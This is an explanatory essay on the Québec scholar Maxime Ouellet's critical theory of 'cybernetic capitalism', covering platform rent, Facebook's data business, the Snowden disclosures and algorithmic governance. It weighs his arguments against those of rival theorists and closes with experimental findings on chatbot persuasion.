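# Maxime Ouellet on algorithmic capitalism, platforms and the digital economy

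## Who Ouellet is and what he means by cybernetic capitalism

Maxime Ouellet is a professor at the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He studies how communication contributes to changes in capitalism, above all the rise of platforms, which are digital services such as Facebook, Google and Amazon through which other people trade, work and talk. He writes within critical theory, the tradition of the Frankfurt School, which combined Marx's economics with a critique of mass culture and scientific reason. He argues that the big platforms get most of their income from rent, meaning income from controlling access to something rather than producing it, and that investors value the data those firms control as a financial asset. He also argues that automated prediction and feedback are taking over functions that public debate and law used to serve.

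Ouellet calls this economy "cybernetic capitalism", by which he means a capitalism that builds data collection, feedback and automated control into every sector. Cybernetics, which dates from the 1940s, is the science of control through information and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. The usual example is a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and corrects it. Ouellet has sharply criticised the rival theory of "algorithmic capital" put forward by Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau, who see a new regime of accumulation based on data and algorithms.

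### Career and works

In the author's note to *Baudrillard et la critique de l’économie politique* (2021), an essay on the French sociologist Jean Baudrillard, Ouellet lists two research groups besides his UQAM post. CRICIS is an inter-university centre on communication, information and society; GRISQ studies information and everyday surveillance. His other main texts on the subject are:

- *Esquisse d’une approche culturelle de l’économie politique internationale* (2009), an article on what many writers then called the "global information society"
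- *La tyrannie de la valeur* (2014), a collection on renewing critical theory that he edited with Éric Martin
- *La révolution culturelle du capital* (2016), his book on cybernetic capitalism
- a paper on cybernetics and social control, with André Mondoux and Marc Ménard, in a collection from CRICIS (2017)
- *Marx et la critique de la technique* (2020), and in the same year *Capitalisme cybernétique et gouvernance algorithmique à l’ère de l’Anthropocène* (2020), which deals with digital technology and the ecological crisis
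- *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), with *Logique algorithmique et reproduction sociétale* (2021), his introduction to the journal issue that contains it
- *La dialectique ou l’organisation* (2021), on artificial intelligence and the automation of knowledge
- *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (2024), his critique of Durand Folco and Martineau's book *Le capital algorithmique*

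### The 2016 book and the year 1984

The book's title means "the cultural revolution of capital". According to its blurb, Ouellet argues that culture and political institutions once set the norms people lived by. Under global capitalism, cybernetic communication becomes the supreme regulator, and the law of market value replaces every other norm. He compares the outcome to the "new man" that totalitarian regimes dreamed of producing. He thinks both enthusiasts for the new technologies and people who fear them miss this because they leave out political economy.

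Ouellet chose 1984 because the United States was starting to deregulate telecommunications, Apple launched the Macintosh, and George Orwell's novel had made the year a symbol. He had already opened the 2009 article with an Apple advertisement that set the computer beside works by Marx, Engels, Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, under a slogan saying, in effect, that it was time a capitalist made a revolution. He takes the joke seriously. Protest movements had once seen the computer as an emblem of alienation, but the "Californian ideology", a blend of counterculture and free-market enterprise, turned it into an emblem of freedom. Ouellet argues more generally that a society adopts a new technology only after a change of meaning like this has justified it.

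The year 1984 is better understood as a symbol than as a cause. In the 2009 article, the decisive events come about a decade earlier, when governments let exchange rates float and, in 1973, a derivatives market in Chicago, the interbank network SWIFT and Reuters's electronic currency service all started. The article cites 1984 mostly for a remark by Walter Wriston, the head of Citicorp, that an "information standard" had replaced the gold standard. In the Baudrillard essay, Ouellet picks another founding act, President Nixon's decision to end the dollar's convertibility into gold.

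Martin Blais (2017), who teaches social communication at Saint Paul University, praised the book in *De la pertinence de la pensée marxiste*. He called it extremely abstract and ambitious, thought that it succeeded, and compared its analytical force to that of Nicos Poulantzas, a leading Marxist theorist of the 1970s. His only criticism of the book on its own terms was that Ouellet uses "fetishism", "cybernetics" and "dialectic" vaguely and a little too often, although the whole analysis depends on them. But Blais also rejected the approach itself. He saw a "system determinism" in it, and he doubted that reflection on other people's texts, however learned, can produce more than a coherent statement.

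The criticism about vague terms has some merit, and it could also apply to the title. The blurb uses "cultural revolution" to mean the replacement of all norms by market value. In his 2021 article on algorithmic governance, Ouellet ties the phrase to the computer's change of image in California, and by 2024 he uses it for a new theory of the market. These events are connected, but the evidence for each is different, and a claim about one could be true even if the claims about the others were false.

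### Why "cybernetic" and not "surveillance"

Ouellet writes in the Baudrillard essay that he prefers the term "cybernetic capitalism" to "surveillance capitalism", the best-known name for the big platforms' business. The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff made the latter famous in a 2019 book. Ouellet explains in a footnote that he wants one term to cover the information multinationals, the computerisation of biology and algorithmic trading on financial markets. Surveillance describes only part of that. A trading program can buy and sell on price signals without monitoring anyone's private life, but it runs on the same principle of measurement, feedback and correction. Ouellet credits "cybernetic capitalism" to Kevin Robins, who used it in 1988, and Michael Peters.

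Ouellet also has a political reason. He complains that critics of surveillance capitalism tend to denounce harm to privacy on behalf of a "good capitalism" that would respect the consumer's free choice. He calls that criticism necessary, along with the demand for more transparent algorithms, but thinks it leaves the deeper structure of the economy alone. Better consent forms can satisfy someone who objects to surveillance, but not someone who objects to automated steering.

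In practice, the preference is mild. He still uses "surveillance capitalism" in the essay where he states this preference, and elsewhere he lists platform, cybernetic and surveillance capitalism as names for the same institutional form. Part of the history he relies on comes from "Surveillance Capitalism", a 2014 article by John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney.

### The corporation and planned consumption

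Marx analysed a capitalism of owner-run firms that competed on price. Around 1900, the large joint-stock corporation, owned by shareholders and run by managers, became central to the economy. What followed is usually called advanced capitalism, in which large corporations plan and manage their markets instead of competing mainly on price. Ouellet argues in the 2024 critique that many Marxists never adjusted their theory to this change.

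Ouellet thinks the first person to see this change was Thorstein Veblen, an American economist who published *The Theory of Business Enterprise* in 1904. The corporation accumulates through capitalisation, which means pricing an asset by the income it is expected to bring. Many of the important assets are intangible. They are non-physical claims on future income, such as patents, brands, mergers, alliances with other firms, and formal or informal understandings with governments. They often secure that income by keeping competitors away from it.

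Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, two American Marxists of the 1960s, argued that firms that control their markets have to create demand for their goods. Industrial innovation keeps raising output, and these firms will not sell the extra goods by cutting prices against each other. Instead they rely on what Baran and Sweezy called the "sales effort", which includes advertising, marketing and products designed to wear out or go out of fashion. Public spending, above all on the military, absorbs more of the surplus. The need to create demand leads to consumer profiling, because a firm that plans consumption needs to know who buys what and how to hold their attention. Ouellet holds that marketing departments developed techniques for both, which the GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft) later took over.

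In 2021 Ouellet places the origin in the early twentieth century, with the rise of the corporation; in 2024 he places it after the Second World War. He also quotes the historian Christophe Masutti, for whom the commercial use of data began with computers themselves. All of these dates precede Facebook by decades, so the main point holds, but Ouellet only sketches the lineage and doesn't work out a full history of marketing.

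Ouellet's account of military spending is weaker. Following Foster and McChesney, he explains early artificial intelligence and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, by the need to absorb the surplus of large corporations. Public money did pay for both. But an economy's need for spending is not a motive that anyone acts on, and it can't explain why the money went to computer networks rather than more tanks. Blais's worry about system determinism applies here.

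### Hayek and the market as a transmitter of information

Ouellet regards the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek as the chief theorist of neoliberalism. In a 1945 essay, Hayek changed the question economists ask about markets from how best to allocate scarce resources to how a society can use knowledge, much of it tacit, that is scattered among millions of people. No planning office could collect this knowledge, but prices make collecting it unnecessary. When tin grows scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

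In his 2009 article, Ouellet argues that Hayek's theory turns the market into a feedback loop, in which entrepreneurs adjust to signals from their surroundings and thereby send out new ones. Capitalism "becomes cybernetic" at this point because the goal becomes removing the "noise" that keeps prices from carrying information, and bankers and politicians come to count state regulation as noise. Hayek also had a political purpose, which was to show that socialist planning was impossible. Ouellet adds that Hayek refused to accept that a "society" exists over and above individuals, since anyone who accepted this might want to plan for it.

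Ouellet illustrates the idea with finance. Eugene Fama's theory of efficient markets, which draws on Hayek, holds that a share price reflects what the market collectively knows about a firm's prospects. Related research helped traders price derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset, and the calculations required powerful computers. Banks therefore bought machines and networks, while IBM, AT&T and other technology firms came to see banks as a source of growth. Ouellet names deals between Merrill Lynch and IBM, AT&T and Quotron, and Citicorp and Reuters. This is the best-documented part of his theory, because one can trace the idea from an economist's model to the equipment that banks bought.

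Hayek's link to cybernetics itself is looser. Ouellet wrote in 2024 that Hayek redefined the market on cybernetic postulates, but Hayek's 1945 essay came out three years before Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* gave the science its name. It seems safer to say that Hayek's ideas in 1945 resembled cybernetics than that they were based on it. Ouellet also cites Hayek's influence on Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s. That influence is real, but it came through Hayek's work on the psychology of perception, so we can learn little about markets from it.

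### Freitag on how societies hold together

Ouellet takes his picture of society from Michel Freitag, a sociologist who taught at UQAM and died in 2009. Freitag asked how societies reproduce themselves, or keep their order over time. Traditional societies do this through culture, in which a common language and inherited customs give people's acts their meaning. Modern societies add political institutions, through which citizens can argue in public about their aims and turn the result into law. Freitag called this "the institutionalisation of the capacity to institutionalise". He thought postmodern societies were moving to a "decisional-operational" mode, in which organisations and technical systems adjust behaviour directly, without people first having to agree on a purpose.

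Suppose a town is short of water (the example is not Freitag's). Custom may settle who draws from the well and when. A council may debate and pass a by-law. Or a smart meter may raise the price minute by minute until people use less. The meter might save the most water, but it gives residents no rule to read, dispute or vote to repeal.

Ouellet calls language, law and politics "mediations" because they are shared institutions through which people give meaning and direction to what they do. His 2021 article on algorithmic governance describes a shift from power, the capacity to set a general norm that then guides particular acts, to control, the capacity to act on conduct directly, without law or politics in between. He uses "algorithmic governance" to mean control by automated prediction and feedback.

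Ouellet also follows Freitag in departing from Marx on law and the state. Marx, as Ouellet reads him in *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, treated them as forms of alienation that grow out of the commodity, whereas Freitag saw them as conditions of freedom. Ouellet therefore defends parliaments, courts and public argument even though he is a severe critic of capitalism, and he thinks critical theory should defend such mediations as well as expose domination. He grants that Freitag's concept of modernity is an ideal type. Actual parliaments excluded most of the population for much of their history, which makes the loss he describes seem smaller than he suggests.

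### Platforms as a late stage of something older

Ouellet brings the corporation, Hayek and Freitag together in a "triple revolution" that is managerial, cybernetic and neoliberal. The corporation let managers steer their environment, where the market had once constrained them. Cybernetics, which grew up around American military research in the 1940s and the Cold War, offered a science of steering. Neoliberal economists then described the market itself as a steering mechanism. Ouellet uses Freitag's term "operational mode" for the resulting society, in which organisations take over the sovereignty of the state.

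Corporate planning, which pushes the market aside, is hard to reconcile with Hayek's defence of it. Ouellet's description of the platform suggests how he would reply. In his account, the pyramid-shaped corporation broke up into networks under pressure from investors and then became the platform, which blurs the line between hierarchy and market. Buyers and sellers on Amazon deal with each other as in a market, but the firm's algorithms coordinate them. He concludes that platforms remain hierarchies, despite their owners' claims of openness.

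Ouellet finds the same sequence in the history of artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, was also a management theorist, and the "expert systems" of his school broke office decisions into steps much as Frederick Taylor had broken up manual work. These systems suited the big hierarchical firm, while neural networks, which learn from data without a programmer writing every rule, suit the platform. The parallel is suggestive, but Ouellet also gives a plainer explanation for the timing. Until the 1990s, neural networks lacked data and computing power, and expert systems needed costly specialists to keep them up to date.

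Overall, Ouellet claims that platforms extend a development that began long before the internet, with the corporation around 1900, cybernetics in the 1940s and computerised finance in the 1970s. He traces the origins of platforms well, but is less good at measuring what changed when one firm could profile a billion people individually and correct its guesses within seconds, which no marketing department could do in 1955. Durand Folco and Martineau, who date the break to about 2007, think this difference is large enough to need a new theory.

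## Facebook: how a platform profits from personal data

Facebook charges its users nothing and earns its money from advertisers. Ouellet asks what the advertisers are paying for, and why investors value the company so far above the cost of its buildings and machines. Éric George (2019) published Ouellet's chapter on the subject in *Numérisation de la société et enjeux sociopolitiques 1*. The chapter is titled "Capital as Power: Facebook and the Symbolic Monopoly Rent" in the English edition, *Digitalization of Society and Socio-Political Issues. 1*.

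*À propos de la numérisation de la société*, George's introduction to the volume, sums up the argument. A few corporations dominate the sector, and Facebook accumulates capital through a "symbolic monopoly rent". Profit still matters, but the firm aims above all to increase its capacity to accumulate power, and its capital is a "symbolic quantification" of that power. *Revendiquer le salariat ou comment court-circuiter le cycle d’accumulation du capital*, an article on social media and wages, credits this view of capital to the political economists Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler, who treat a company's market value as a measure of its owners' power over society. They also reject Marx's theory that labour creates value, a theory Ouellet relies on in 2024.

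### From a conversation to a share price

In later texts, Ouellet explains how the rent arises. People talk, post pictures and react to one another, and the platform records it all. In his 2021 article on algorithmic governance, Ouellet calls these acts "symbolic exchanges", because people use them to share meaning. The platform turns them into data, which it can sell or hold as an asset. It also tries to quantify emotions and other things that had no numbers before, for example with software that scores a text as happy or angry.

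The platform restricts access to data because data that anyone could use would bring in no rent. Ouellet argues in the 2024 critique that the platform turns knowledge people have produced together, outside the legal boundaries of the firm, into an intangible asset. It then charges for access to cloud computing, to data-processing software or, in Facebook's case, to users' profiles. In *De la capture à l'asservissement*, a study of Facebook and French-language journalists, Lamoureux and Roy cite Ursula Huws, who studies digital labour. She compares platforms to twentieth-century landowners who made fortunes by renting out billboards beside busy motorways, though platforms have much better information about who sees the advertisements.

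Advertisers bid for that access in automated auctions, which put a price on the platform's predictions of what users will do. Investors then estimate how much the auctions will earn in future years and value the company accordingly.

An example, which is not Ouellet's, shows why this last step matters. Suppose a platform expects to earn $10 a year from each user indefinitely, and investors want a return of 5%. They will pay $10 ÷ 0.05, or $200, for that income. If they later expect $12 a year, the price rises to $240 before the platform has received any of the extra income. A shareholder who sells then keeps the $40 gain even if the extra income never arrives. The price can also rise with no change in expected income. If investors accept a return of 4%, they will pay $250 for the original $10 a year.

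But investors price any business, even a bakery, by its expected income, so capitalisation can't show that the income is rent. The claim that it is rent depends on restricted access. One could test it by estimating how much less advertisers would pay Facebook if its rivals held the same data. The difference would be rent, and the rest would be payment for a service that Facebook built and that needs engineers and servers. Ouellet doesn't try to separate the two in the 2021 or 2024 texts, so his claim that platforms' income is mainly rent remains plausible but unmeasured.

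### User profiles as derivatives

In the Baudrillard essay, Ouellet compares a user's profile with a financial derivative, an idea he takes from the sociologist Adam Arvidsson. Banks can gather thousands of loans, separate the risks attached to each and recombine fragments of them into a new product. The buyer doesn't need to know any of the borrowers. Once traders have reduced different assets to abstract risks, they can compare and exchange them.

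Facebook builds profiles in a similar way. Its software finds that people who read and click as a particular woman does often buy a tent, so it shows her an advertisement for one, though it may have no record that she wants it. Her profile therefore consists partly of other people's behaviour. Ouellet calls the result a virtual identity that doesn't match the real person. This seems right, and it implies, though he doesn't say so, that deleting her account would remove very little of what the platform can infer about people like her.

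He also compares the auctions with futures markets, which set a price today for goods that will change hands later. The auction similarly sets a price today on what a user will do tomorrow. This comparison is weaker, because a futures contract commits two parties to a trade on a fixed date, and either can usually transfer it. An advertiser buys the chance to show an advertisement now, generally can't resell it, and can check within weeks whether sales went up. Ouellet also writes that a derivative no longer corresponds to any fundamental value. This is too strong, since the price of a wheat future converges on the price of wheat as the delivery date approaches.

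Advertisers might still be overpaying. Ouellet calls the business highly speculative and cites Tim Hwang's 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*, whose title likens online advertising to the mortgages behind the 2008 crash. But whether advertisements work is an empirical question that the comparison with derivatives can't resolve.

### Zuboff's behavioural surplus

Ouellet takes his description of the auctions from Shoshana Zuboff. She argues that platforms collect more data than they need to run their services. They use the excess, which she calls "behavioural surplus", to predict what people will do, and these predictions are the commodity they sell to advertisers.

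Besides complaining that critics of surveillance want a better-behaved capitalism, Ouellet objects on economic grounds that Zuboff presents a new logic of accumulation without placing it in the longer history of corporations that plan consumption. He thinks the new development is that financial markets value data as a class of intangible asset. A firm that sells a commodity has to make another one, whereas Facebook keeps its data as an asset and charges repeatedly for its use. Ouellet's account better explains the share price, but Zuboff's is closer to the daily business, because advertisers buy something specific every time they win an auction.

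### Is posting on Facebook work?

In *Les quatre moments du travail à l'ère du capital algorithmique*, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) criticise Zuboff on different grounds. They remark that her surveillance capitalists don't seem to exploit any workers. Similarly, they think theories of platform rent play down production and labour, though they agree that rent is a very important part of the business.

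Their own concept of "algorithmic labour" is very broad. It includes Congolese miners who dig coltan for electronic components, factory workers who assemble phones in Shenzhen, domestic workers who find jobs through apps, and people who label data for a few cents per task. They cite an estimate by the sociologist Antonio Casilli that the median worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, earns less than $2 an hour.

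Martineau and Durand Folco also include ordinary users, while acknowledging that this is controversial. When someone likes a photo, they help the platform rank its content, give it more data to sell or show investors, and provide an example for training its algorithms. Martineau and Durand Folco conclude that this activity produces economic value, and that it can be useful to call it work even when people enjoy it.

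Ouellet replies that the two confuse creating value, generating surplus value (what workers produce beyond their pay) and appropriating surplus value. Following the economist Duncan Foley, he says that the information economy is mainly a matter of appropriation. Suppose a shoe company's workers produce $100 of surplus value and the company spends $15 of it on Facebook advertisements (again, not his example). On this view, Facebook appropriates $15 that the shoe workers produced, and the users whose posts appear next to the advertisements produced none of it.

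In his supporting argument, Ouellet mistakenly writes that, in Marx's terms, a commodity's value represents the time needed to reproduce labour power, the worker's capacity to work. Marx usually defined a commodity's value by the labour time society needs to produce it. Suppose a worker works eight hours, and the goods she lives on take five hours to produce. For Marx, she adds eight hours of value, her wage is worth five, and her employer keeps three. If she added only five hours of value, there would be no surplus value for Facebook or anyone else to appropriate.

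Ouellet then uses a test closer to Marx's. He says that data and algorithms have no exchange value because the time needed to reproduce knowledge tends towards zero. This argument works for a finished formula, which anyone can copy in almost no time, but less well for behavioural data, which goes out of date. An advertiser can't learn what people want this week from a copy of last year's file. To find that out, the platform needs people to keep clicking.

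The need for fresh data doesn't make clicking productive labour, however. An orchard also has to bear fruit every year, but we don't regard its trees as working for the landowner. Ouellet could have argued more simply that users sell no labour power and receive no wage, so Marx's comparison between the wage and the working day doesn't apply to them. Martineau and Durand Folco would probably not accept a wage as the test. They cite Huws's view that more and more unpaid activity is directly productive for firms.

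His argument is least convincing for OnlyFans, where he also denies that people who post erotic content do value-producing work. Many of them sell subscriptions and the platform takes a commission, so what they do is more like driving for Uber than chatting with friends.

Ouellet's position is closer to Martineau and Durand Folco's than the tone of his critique suggests. They describe a platform that leaves the production of value to an "ecosystem" around it and then tries to capture, enclose and control that value. Ouellet could have written much the same, and he agrees that the big firms depend on subcontracted workers who produce value under severe exploitation. He charges Martineau and Durand Folco with overlooking appropriation, but they had already discussed it in their article, published a year before his critique.

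The remaining dispute has political consequences. Users can demand wages if posting is work, but if platform income is rent, it makes more sense to tax it or open up access to the data. *Revendiquer le salariat* associates Ouellet's 2016 book with a third response, which is to leave the networks en masse and rebuild political communities elsewhere.

Ouellet's own work also contains a tension. In 2019, according to George's summary, he treated Facebook's capital as a measure of power, whereas in 2024 he treats its income as a share of the value that wage workers produce. Nitzan and Bichler don't think labour value explains prices or profits at all, so someone who fully accepts their theory has no need to ask who creates the value. Ouellet would need to explain how the two theories fit together.

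### Rent without feudalism

The French economist Cédric Durand argued in *Techno-féodalisme* (2020) that platforms prey on the rest of the economy instead of producing. Lamoureux and Roy explain that a feudal lord took part of the peasants' harvest by force, whereas a capitalist profits from the extra hours employees work. Supporters of the techno-feudal thesis think platforms are bringing back the lord's method, and Lamoureux and Roy cite Ouellet's 2019 chapter in support of this view.

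In 2021 Ouellet drew on Durand, writing that platforms accumulate in a predatory way and that the public sphere is undergoing a "refeudalisation". By 2024 he calls the feudal thesis problematic, as do his two opponents. He still thinks platforms collect a rent, but no longer considers it feudal. The change is smaller than it looks, because "refeudalisation" is the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's old term for the decline of public debate and doesn't imply that a new mode of production has arrived.

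His reason comes from Moishe Postone, a historian and reader of Marx. Capitalists compete by finding ways to produce more goods with less labour. If labour is the source of value, these improvements reduce the value available, and firms have to sell ever more goods to obtain the same value. The strongest firms protect themselves by turning knowledge into patents, software and data that others must pay to use. Rent-seeking is therefore a result of capitalist competition. This account is better than the feudal one because a platform that stops innovating may lose its position, while a lord could keep his land without innovating. But it depends on the labour theory of value.

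News publishing shows that Facebook has real power over access to readers. In 2015 Facebook changed its algorithm to favour video, which led large media companies to produce more of it. Lamoureux and Roy report that one publisher got 35–45% of its website traffic from Facebook in 2017, and that American outlets lost much of their Facebook traffic from 2018. They also hold that Meta draws a rent from publishers' content, but events in Canada make that doubtful. In June 2023 Canada passed a law modelled largely on an Australian one that had forced Google and Facebook to negotiate with publishers. From August, Meta blocked news sharing for its Canadian users. It probably wouldn't have given up this content so readily if it had been earning much from it.

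### A new regime, or finance with better data?

Martineau and Durand Folco argue that a new regime of accumulation has come to dominate the world economy over roughly the past fifteen years. It builds on and goes beyond financialised neoliberalism, in which shareholders' demands shape what firms do. Among other things, they argue that algorithms now allocate digital work, shape people's access to information and have become the main object of competition between firms. Police forces, armies, hospitals and schools also use algorithms.

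Ouellet tells a longer story, starting with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities and businesses patent the results of publicly funded research. Some federal agencies had already allowed this case by case, so Ouellet overstates the break when he says that the principles of open science had previously ruled it out. Around the same time, shareholders pressed corporations for high short-term returns, and managers responded by contracting out risky research. New rules let American pension funds invest in firms that had patents but no revenue, and the funds' money fed the internet bubble that burst in 2000. Meanwhile, deregulation of communications allowed media and technology companies to merge.

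Ouellet says the digital economy relied mainly on intellectual property from 1990 to 2008, and that personal data became the new source of financial value after the financial crisis. This date fits Facebook, which built most of its advertising business after 2008, better than it fits Google, which was already auctioning advertisements in the early 2000s. Ouellet's opponents date the new regime they describe to almost the same time, so they agree with him that something changed in those years but disagree about how much.

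For the larger question, Ouellet relies on Matthieu Montalban and two co-authors from the French "regulation" school, which studies the institutions, such as wage bargaining, money and competition, that keep a pattern of growth stable for a time. They find that platforms developed within the financialised regime, still depend on finance and speed up existing trends, and that the ranking of institutions has hardly changed. Martineau and Durand Folco ask a different question. Algorithms may well have changed how people find work and information while investors continued to decide which firms grow. Ouellet has the better case on the narrower economic meaning of "regime".

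In support, Ouellet cites Dick Bryan, Michael Rafferty and Duncan Wigan to say that intangible assets make up 95% of the value of the five largest listed companies, the GAFAM. Analysts usually obtain such numbers by subtracting the value of a company's physical assets from its market value. The remainder includes patents and data, but also the brand, staff skills and investors' hopes for growth. The group also includes Apple, which sells phones, and Amazon, which delivers parcels. The figure shows that investors pay far more for expected income than for equipment, but not that this income comes from data or that it is rent.

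### The AI boom

Spending on AI poses a difficulty for a theory of intangible rent. Ouellet wrote in 2024 that producing physical goods is no longer the main source of the big firms' profits. Since then, technology companies have spent enormous sums on buildings, chips and power supplies, all of which are tangible assets.

Ouellet could answer with an argument he made in 2021. He noted that the technology giants compare their cloud services to electricity, and argued that they were taking over the "means of cognition" that other firms need. If only a handful of companies can afford the largest data centres, the cost of building them keeps competitors out much as a patent does. Part of the spending also fits his picture of subcontracting, since Nvidia, the best-known seller of AI chips, designs them and pays other companies to make them. But this defence changes the theory, because the income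 would now come from controlling scarce physical equipment that wears out and needs replacing, and the main asset would no longer be "intangible".

Ouellet argues that a rent exists only because institutions allow someone to restrict access, so the investors who pay for it cannot easily know its future size. They therefore need a shared story about it, which he calls a "convention", following the economist André Orléan. He thinks enthusiasm for big data and then for generative AI is such a story, which the financial community produces to keep alive the hope that future revenue will justify the investment. In *Facebook*, Christian Fuchs makes a similar argument about "web 2.0", a label he thinks helped persuade investors after the 2000 crash that the internet had started afresh.

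A company has to pay for a data centre before it knows what the centre will earn, so much of the spending must rest on what investors expect. But an expectation that keeps investors confident can also be correct. AI systems have become far more capable since Ouellet wrote his critique, and he offers no way to tell a well-founded expectation from an inflated one. His theory of rent does give a reason to watch whether the owners of the data centres end up competing hard on price. If they do, they will secure very little rent from the large computing capacity they have built.

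## The Snowden disclosures, surveillance and automated communication

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents about the agency's mass surveillance. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans and obtaining users' data from Google, Facebook and other technology companies. Most critics described a state that had become too powerful and was destroying privacy. Ouellet (2015), in *Cybercapitalisme et totalitarisme*, credited Snowden with alerting the public but argued that most commentators had misunderstood the danger. He agreed that the collection of personal data had a totalitarian tendency, but he located it in global capitalism more than in the state.

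Ouellet expanded the argument in a paper with André Mondoux and Marc Ménard on big data, the mass collection and predictive analysis of digital traces. The paper appeared in George and Hübner's *[Méta]morphoses numériques de la culture et des médias* (2017). The three argue that big data threatens privacy less than it threatens public life, meaning the political debate that, for Freitag, modern institutions made possible.

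In both texts, Ouellet traces the NSA's methods to marketing. He writes that IBM's mathematicians analysed barcode data in the 1990s to predict what shoppers would buy, and that the algorithms the NSA used to piece together the identity of a potential terrorist came from this work. He gives no source in either text, and intelligence agencies were intercepting and sorting messages long before shops had barcodes. His own history of cybernetics also starts with military research. Methods seem more likely to have passed in both directions than only from marketing to intelligence.

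He also borrows the political theorist Sheldon Wolin's term "inverted totalitarianism" to describe a system in which the state subcontracts its power to discipline people to the communication industries, which mix surveillance with entertainment, and the public loses interest in politics. Snowden's documents fit the claim about subcontracting, since the NSA didn't need to compile a record of everyone's friends and interests when Facebook already had one. But they are no evidence that people had stopped caring about politics, and their disclosure set off a political argument in many countries.

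### A special sense of "totalitarian"

Ouellet and his co-authors use the word "totalitarian" in a sense taken from the French philosopher Jean Vioulac, who wrote that capitalism "is a totalitarianism and its ideology is neoliberalism". In this sense, a system is totalitarian when a single logic takes over every part of life, even if nobody gives orders. The word usually describes a regime such as Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, in which one party uses terror to control the whole of society. Under capitalism, the single logic is that of market value, which spreads by attaching numbers to things that had none. Facebook counts friends, so its users can compare their popularity, and dating sites create what Ouellet and his co-authors call a market for love. People adjust their behaviour to the numbers and experience this as freedom because no institution has forced them.

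This describes something real, but it blurs an important difference in what people risk. Someone who ignores her friend count loses very little, whereas Snowden was charged under the Espionage Act and has lived in Russia since 2013. A government can imprison people based on what it knows about them. Ouellet could answer that markets also do serious harm. In the 2015 article, he gives an estimate that algorithms carried out 40% of financial transactions, and he says their decisions can put people out of work or bankrupt a state. That is a good reason to regulate automated trading, but the argument for regulation doesn't require using the same word for a stock exchange and a police state.

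### Why privacy is not enough

An example in the 2017 paper helps to explain why Ouellet thinks privacy protection and transparent algorithms are not enough. Marketing software can set a different price for each customer, for an airline ticket for example, according to sex, age, income or ethnic origin. If a passenger has freely agreed to share her data and the airline has published its formula, she has no complaint about privacy or secrecy, yet nobody has asked the public whether airlines should be allowed to set prices this way. Personal prices also make public debate about the practice less likely, because passengers who never see the same fare may not discover that they have a common grievance.

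Ouellet wants society, not individual passengers, to make this choice. He therefore classes the American legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Frank Pasquale, who have called for more transparent algorithms, as liberal critics of the platforms. The 2017 paper also quotes the technology writer Evgeny Morozov's complaint that most critics of Silicon Valley, whatever their politics, share its neoliberal assumptions.

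But Ouellet draws too sharp a contrast between privacy and public life. The secret ballot keeps votes private so that people can take part in politics without fear, and someone who thinks the police are reading her messages may decide not to organise a protest. Events after the disclosures also count against his gloomier statements. In June 2015, a few months after his article appeared, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Public debate had led to a law that restrained a powerful agency, which is what he thinks modern political institutions are for. However, the law left the advertising business alone, as his argument implies it would.

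### From speech to nudges

In his 2021 article on algorithmic governance, Ouellet describes how communication becomes automatic, starting when speech is turned into data. He distinguishes a symbol, which people have to interpret, from a signal, which only triggers a response. If a woman writes "I'm fine" after a bad week, a friend may realize she isn't, while software that scores emotions may record a happy customer. Ouellet adds in *La dialectique ou l'organisation* that people can use a language to discuss that language, but computer code can't explain itself in this way. This fits the scoring software better than today's chatbots, which may not understand an ambiguous sentence but do more than return a signal, since they can discuss it in ordinary words if asked.

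Following the American political theorist Jodi Dean, Ouellet argues that once speech is data, its circulation starts to count for more than its truth. The most valuable information on a platform is then whatever people repeat most often. The business model partly supports this argument, because a platform that sells attention can earn as much from a lie as from an equally popular fact.

The platform's measurements then begin to serve as norms. The French jurist Alain Supiot, whom Ouellet quotes, describes a change from applying a law that stands above the facts to inferring the norm from measurements of them. For instance, a 50 km/h speed limit still applies when most drivers drive at 60, but an insurer whose software treats the average driver as normal will accept 60, and will accept 65 if everyone speeds up. The 2017 paper holds that politics depends on the gap between what people do and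 what they ought to do, because without it nobody can argue that a common practice is wrong.

The last step is to act on behaviour directly. The economist Richard Thaler and the jurist Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely without forbidding the others. They call the approach "libertarian paternalism". Ouellet calls it soft manipulation and gives the example of web pages that encourage visitors to click on one link rather than another. Prediction can take this further, and the 2017 paper mentions an Amazon patent for starting to ship a product before the customer has paid for it.

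Together, these steps make up what Ouellet calls algorithmic governance. The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy had already called it "algorithmic governmentality". Ouellet avoids her term because it comes from Michel Foucault, who he suspects was drawn to neoliberalism in his later thought. He also likes that "governance" and "cybernetics" share a Greek root related to steering a ship.

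Ouellet's objection to nudging needs more argument than he gives it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Many nudges neither give reasons nor deceive. British law, for example, requires employers to enrol most workers in a pension unless they opt out. This default works largely because people leave it alone, but it deceives nobody, and Parliament debated it before it came into force. Ouellet's criticism applies much better to a nudge that a company tests and adjusts in private for its own profit.

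### What experiments show about persuasion and feeds

If automated steering is as powerful as Ouellet suggests, one might expect weeks of covert persuasion by a machine to influence people a good deal. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

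Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that studies which assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that the strong effects measured in such studies occur outside them.

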